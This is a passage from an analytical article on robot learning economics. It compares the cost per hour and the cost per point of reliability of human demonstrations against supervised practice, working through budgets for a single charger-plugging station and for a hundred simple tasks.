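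| Practice | Attempts | Time limit | Most robot-hours | One person per robot | One person per four robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, two rounds | 600 | 200 s | 33 | $1,700 | $700 |
| Double espresso | 843 | 200 s | 47 | $2,300 | $900 |
| T-shirt with collar facing up | About 1,660 | 200 s | 92 | $4,600 | $1,800 |
| Varied laundry | 737 | 500 s | 102 | $5,100 | $2,000 |
| Boxes, one round | 960 | 600 s | 160 | $8,000 | $3,200 |

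The true hours are probably lower because many attempts finish early, although resets add time. An attempt with corrections needs an operator throughout, while one person might watch four robots during the other attempts. On that basis, a round of box assembly costs up to $5,000, made up of $3,000 for the 360 attempts with corrections (60 hours) and $2,000 for the other 600 (100 hours). The demonstrations, computing and engineering cost extra.

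### Which hour is cheaper

Practice is cheaper per hour whenever

r + s × w < (w + r) / u

Since u is below 1 in any real shift, practice always costs less than demonstrations if each robot has at most one supervisor. With u at 0.3, the two would cost the same only if each robot had almost four supervisors.

That comparison understates the cost of practice, because it compares an hour of practice on the clock with an hour of usable demonstration recording. Practice also loses time to resets and overhead. In RL Token's Ethernet experiment, Xu and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to get 5 minutes of data on the critical phase. If v is the fraction of the time that produces data, an hour of practice data costs (r + s × w) / v. With v at 0.125 and a person at the robot throughout, that is $400, more than twice the $167 for an hour of demonstrations before checking. If one person could watch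 four robots, it would be $160, about the same as the demonstrations.

The value of v depends on the task. An attempt to build a box can last ten minutes, so a one-minute reset wastes little time. Inserting a connector takes seconds, so the reset may take longer than the attempt.

If the 8-to-1 ratio held for all of RL Token's tasks, collecting their 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data would take 2 to 40 hours and cost $100 to $2,000. The 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations the team recorded beforehand would cost $200 to $2,000, so demonstrations would be about half of the total cost.

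### Cost per point of reliability

The price of an hour of training has to be weighed against how much that hour improves the policy. The clearest test is the SOP experiment with groceries. Its 80 extra hours of demonstrations added 3.6 points and would cost $16,000 at $200 an hour, or about $4,400 per point. Its twelve robot-hours of closely supervised practice added 22.9 points and would cost $600, or about $26 per point. The demonstrations probably covered other tasks too, but even if only a third of them were relevant, practice was more than fifty times cheaper per point.

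For a robot that can't yet do the task, the order reverses and demonstrations are cheaper than practice. Cowling's half hour of ball demonstrations would cost about $100, while MT-Opt's 146 robot-hours of practice with the cloth would cost about $2,900 even at $20 an hour. The tasks differ, but that alone doesn't explain a factor of about 30.

The same gain in success rate also removes a larger share of the failures when the starting rate is higher. Going from 60% to 79% removes less than half of the failures, while going from 80% to 99% removes 19 out of 20. A team should therefore compare what demonstrations and practice would each cost to remove its current failures, using the same test for both.

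### One task at one station, from 80% to 99%

Suppose a robot plugs in chargers at one fixed station and succeeds 80% of the time after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations. Each attempt takes a minute, including the reset, an engineer costs $100 an hour, and a person stays with the robot.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Success check, reset routine and force limits, 24 engineer-hours | $2,400 |
| 1,000 practice attempts, 17 hours at $50 | $850 |
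| A second run of the same size, in case the first stalls | $850 |
| Three tests of 300 trials each, 15 hours at $50 | $750 |
| Computing | $500 |
| Total | $5,350 |

A thousand practice attempts is at the top of RL Token's range, so that allowance is fairly generous. Engineering is the largest item, and it would cost less per station if several identical stations shared it.

The tests cost almost as much as one run of practice because verifying a 99% success rate takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99%, the robot has to succeed about 300 times in a row, which a policy with a true rate of 99.8% would do only about 55% of the time. A team that accepts an estimate of "about 99%" can allow a few failures and run one or two tests.

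More demonstrations might not raise success to 99% at any price, because success can level off first, as it seemed to on Cowling's task. If the failure rate instead fell with the number of demonstrations at the exponent that Lin and colleagues found for rooms and mice (−0.68), cutting failures by 95% would take about 82 times as many demonstrations. That is 8,200 demonstrations of 30 seconds each, or 68 hours, at a cost of about $13,700. This is only a rough guide, because the exponent describes scores in new rooms rather than failure rates.

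Even so, the cheapest first step is to record another 100 demonstrations for about $170. If the success rate barely changes, the team has spent an afternoon and has a good reason to pay for practice.

Whether the practice is worth $5,350 depends on how many attempts the station makes. At 1,000 attempts a day, raising the success rate from 80% to 99% prevents 190 failures a day. If a worker takes two minutes to fix each failure, that saves about $250 a day, and the practice pays for itself in three weeks. At 50 attempts a day, it would take more than a year.

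### A hundred simple tasks at a usable level

Suppose a team wants a robot to do 100 simple tasks, such as sorting cutlery or closing drawers, with 80% to 90% success in scenes like those in the demonstrations. The team starts from a strong pretrained model and collects one hour of usable demonstrations per task, the amount of robot data that GEN-1 needed.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, 100 hours at $200 | $20,000 |
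| Props and scene preparation, $100 per task | $10,000 |
| Two more hours for each of the 20 weakest tasks | $8,000 |
| Testing, 50 one-minute trials per task, 83 hours at $50 | $4,200 |
| Computing | $2,000 |
| Total, without any fee for the model | $44,200 |

The riskiest assumption is that each task needs one hour of demonstrations. GEN-1's hour came after half a million hours of pretraining and included some practice. If a weaker model needs five hours per task, the cost in the first row rises to $100,000. If the tasks are as mixed as in the earlier example, where 100 tasks took 340 hours, the demonstrations cost $68,000.

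Practicing all 100 tasks would cost far more. Each task needs its own success check and reset. Even if engineers reuse most of their work and spend only eight hours per task, each task would cost $800 for setup and $850 for practice, or $165,000 for all 100. The team would still have to pay for the demonstrations that get each policy started.

Combining the two makes more sense. The team could collect demonstrations for all 100 tasks, then practice only the ten where failures cost the most. At the single-station price, practicing those ten would add $53,500, which is more than the whole budget for the first stage. That money could buy only the last few points of success on ten tasks, while the first stage makes all 100 usable.

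### Reliability here or success elsewhere

Practice at one station improves reliability at that station, with its table, lighting and power strip, while varied demonstrations improve success in places the robot has never seen. Comparing the totals of the two budgets therefore doesn't show which method is better.

With handheld grippers, the 32-pair recipe costs about $1,500 per task. Lin and colleagues needed four people for an afternoon, or 16 person-hours, which costs $640. If each demonstration lasts 20 seconds, the 1,600 demonstrations come to about nine hours of data, and processing at $100 an hour adds $890. For 100 tasks, the recipe costs about $150,000, more than three times as much as the plan with an hour per task, but its policies also succeed in new rooms.

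Suppose a customer has 50 stations that all look different. The recipe would cost $1,500 once and might give about 90% success at each station, as it did for unplugging a charger in new rooms. Practice would cost about $1,100 per station for 1,000 attempts and one test, or $55,000 in total, excluding shared engineering, and could bring every station close to 99%. If the customer has only one station, the recipe's variety is mostly wasted.

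Practice can also add some variety if robots at several sites share one policy, though someone then has to reset and supervise the robots at each site. SOP's robots shared a policy, but all in one place.

### Signs of the wrong mix

The clearest sign of too many demonstrations is a success rate that falls as the dataset grows. 钛媒体 describes an experiment by the robotics company XDOF in which a robot folded a T-shirt successfully in 20 out of 20 trials. When the team added more recordings that ended with the shirt folded, success fell to 2 out of 20 and then to zero, because the robot copied the pauses, hesitation and repeated grasps in the new recordings. A collector in Beijing noticed the same effect on a smaller scale. She sometimes accidentally closed the gripper on nothing, and the trained robot's gripper later twitched in the same way. When a robot's remaining faults look like its operators'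 habits, the team should remove the poor recordings or switch to practice.

A buyer who pays for data by the hour may not notice that it fails to improve the robot. 钛媒体 distinguishes recordings that are complete, recordings that fit the customer's training software and recordings that improve the robot. A vendor that delivers 1,000 valid hours may have met only the first two standards. In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), robot makers said that purchased data varies in quality and that collection centers lack the complexity of real factories. A buyer can train on the first ten hours before ordering the rest. This might have helped a Chinese team that threw away several hundred hours of recordings because of one wrong setting.

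Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, suggests checking whether a company depends less on human demonstrations over time. He runs a company that sells reinforcement learning and simulation, so he has a financial interest in the answer, but any team can do the check. If the tenth task in a kitchen takes as many demonstration hours as the first, the shared data isn't helping. Teams can check practice the same way. If operators still correct the robot as often after 500 attempts as after 50, s hasn't fallen and the policy probably needs better demonstrations before more practice.

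One sign of too much practice is that the robot does much worse when moved to another station. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time at its own station and 50% at the next one needs demonstrations from more places, not another thousand attempts at the first. Another sign is that most failures happen early in the task, for example when the robot can't find the plug. More practice at inserting the plug won't fix those early failures.

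Idle robots are a sign of a staffing problem. If u in the team's logs is a third of the budgeted value, each demonstration hour costs three times as much as planned. Hiring a second person to reset scenes may then be a better use of money than buying another robot.

The most direct way to compare demonstrations with practice is to measure how many failures each removes per additional $1,000. After every batch of demonstrations or practice, the team runs the same test at the places where the robot will work. If the last $1,000 of practice removed five failures per hundred attempts and the last $1,000 of demonstrations removed one, the team should keep spending on practice until demonstrations remove more failures per dollar.
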